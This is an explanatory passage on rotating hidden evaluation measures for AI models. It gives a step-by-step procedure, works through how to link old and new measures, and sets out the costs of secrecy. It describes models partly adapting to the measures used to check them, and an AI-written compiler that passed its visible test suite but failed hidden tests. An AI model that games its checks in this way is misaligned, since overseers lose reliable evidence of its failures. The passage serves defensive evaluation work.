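Developers can limit how long each hidden measure influences their decisions by replacing it regularly. They should rotate the measures they use for checking, not the terms in the reward. If they reward acceptance in January and persistence in February, the model still retains what it learned from acceptance, so acceptance won't automatically become an independent check again.

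A practical procedure is:

1. Assemble a pool of measures that rely on different evidence, and compare each with a random audit before using it.
2. Freeze the candidate model, then draw at random the measures that will count in the launch decision. Let someone outside the product team make the draw.
3. Log every decision that a measure influences. As a starting guess, retire it after ten launch decisions or three months, whichever comes first, and sooner if an audit shows that its recall has dropped.
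4. Before retiring a measure, calculate the old and new ones on the same sessions for at least two model versions.
5. Publish the retired measure and its results, so that staff can examine past decisions.
6. Keep repeating the random audit unchanged. Never rotate it.

For a product with frequent releases, the ten decisions in step 3 matter more than the three months. At one release every five hours, a team would make ten decisions in about two days. The team will run out of hidden measures unless it saves them for occasional major decisions.

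The overlap in step 4 links the old and new series. Suppose the old measure flags 10 percent of sessions for version 41 and the new one flags 15 percent. Developers can then multiply the old series by 1.5 to put both on the same chart. For version 42, the old measure flags 8 percent, which converts to 12 percent on the new scale, but the new measure still flags 15 percent. With 5,000 sessions per version, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Either the old measure now misses some failures it used to detect, or the two measures detect different kinds of failure. Developers should audit both versions before drawing a single trend line.

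The overlap should cover at least two versions, one to calculate the factor of 1.5 and another to test it. It should also cover a typical mix of users and tasks. Otherwise an unusual period, such as a holiday week, could distort the link for months.

### What rotation and secrecy cost

Even careful linking of successive measures can produce a false trend. Suppose the true failure rate stays constant, but each measure falls by 5 percent during its three months in use because the model has partly adapted to it. Developers scale each new measure to match the old one at the end of that period. After eight rotations, or two years, the linked series will have fallen to 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent of its starting value, even though nothing has improved. The random audit has to stay the same so that developers can detect this drift.

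Secrecy can also make staff trust their company less. A team may suspect that managers chose a measure after seeing the results, especially if the team loses a bonus. Drawing the measure at random from a published list and recording the draw makes this harder to do and easier to disprove. Secret measures are harder to correct, because fewer people can notice when one penalizes a group such as programmers who work in an unusual language.

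Users may accept that a company keeps a scoring formula private but object to hidden recording of their behavior. As with randomized exploration, developers should disclose what they log, even if they don't say which calculation they will use to decide on the next launch.

Finally, a new measure may have the same flaw as the one it replaces. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed every test in the standard suite of more than 900 programs that its developers had used, but it passed 83.3 percent of the hidden tests for *SpecBench*. In nearly all its failures, it accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected. The standard suite didn't test for this, so replacing it with another 900 valid programs would not have exposed the problem.

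The 83.3 percent may overstate how well the compiler works, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the standard suite. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 66 percent of the other 149.

Developers can check whether a proposed measure shares a flaw with the current one by testing it on failures the current one missed. Suppose an audit finds 100 failures, of which the current measure flagged 15. One candidate flags 20, including 14 of those 15, so it finds only 6 that the current measure missed. Another flags 18, including 15 that the current measure missed. The second is the better replacement despite its slightly lower recall, because it finds more of the failures the team has been missing.
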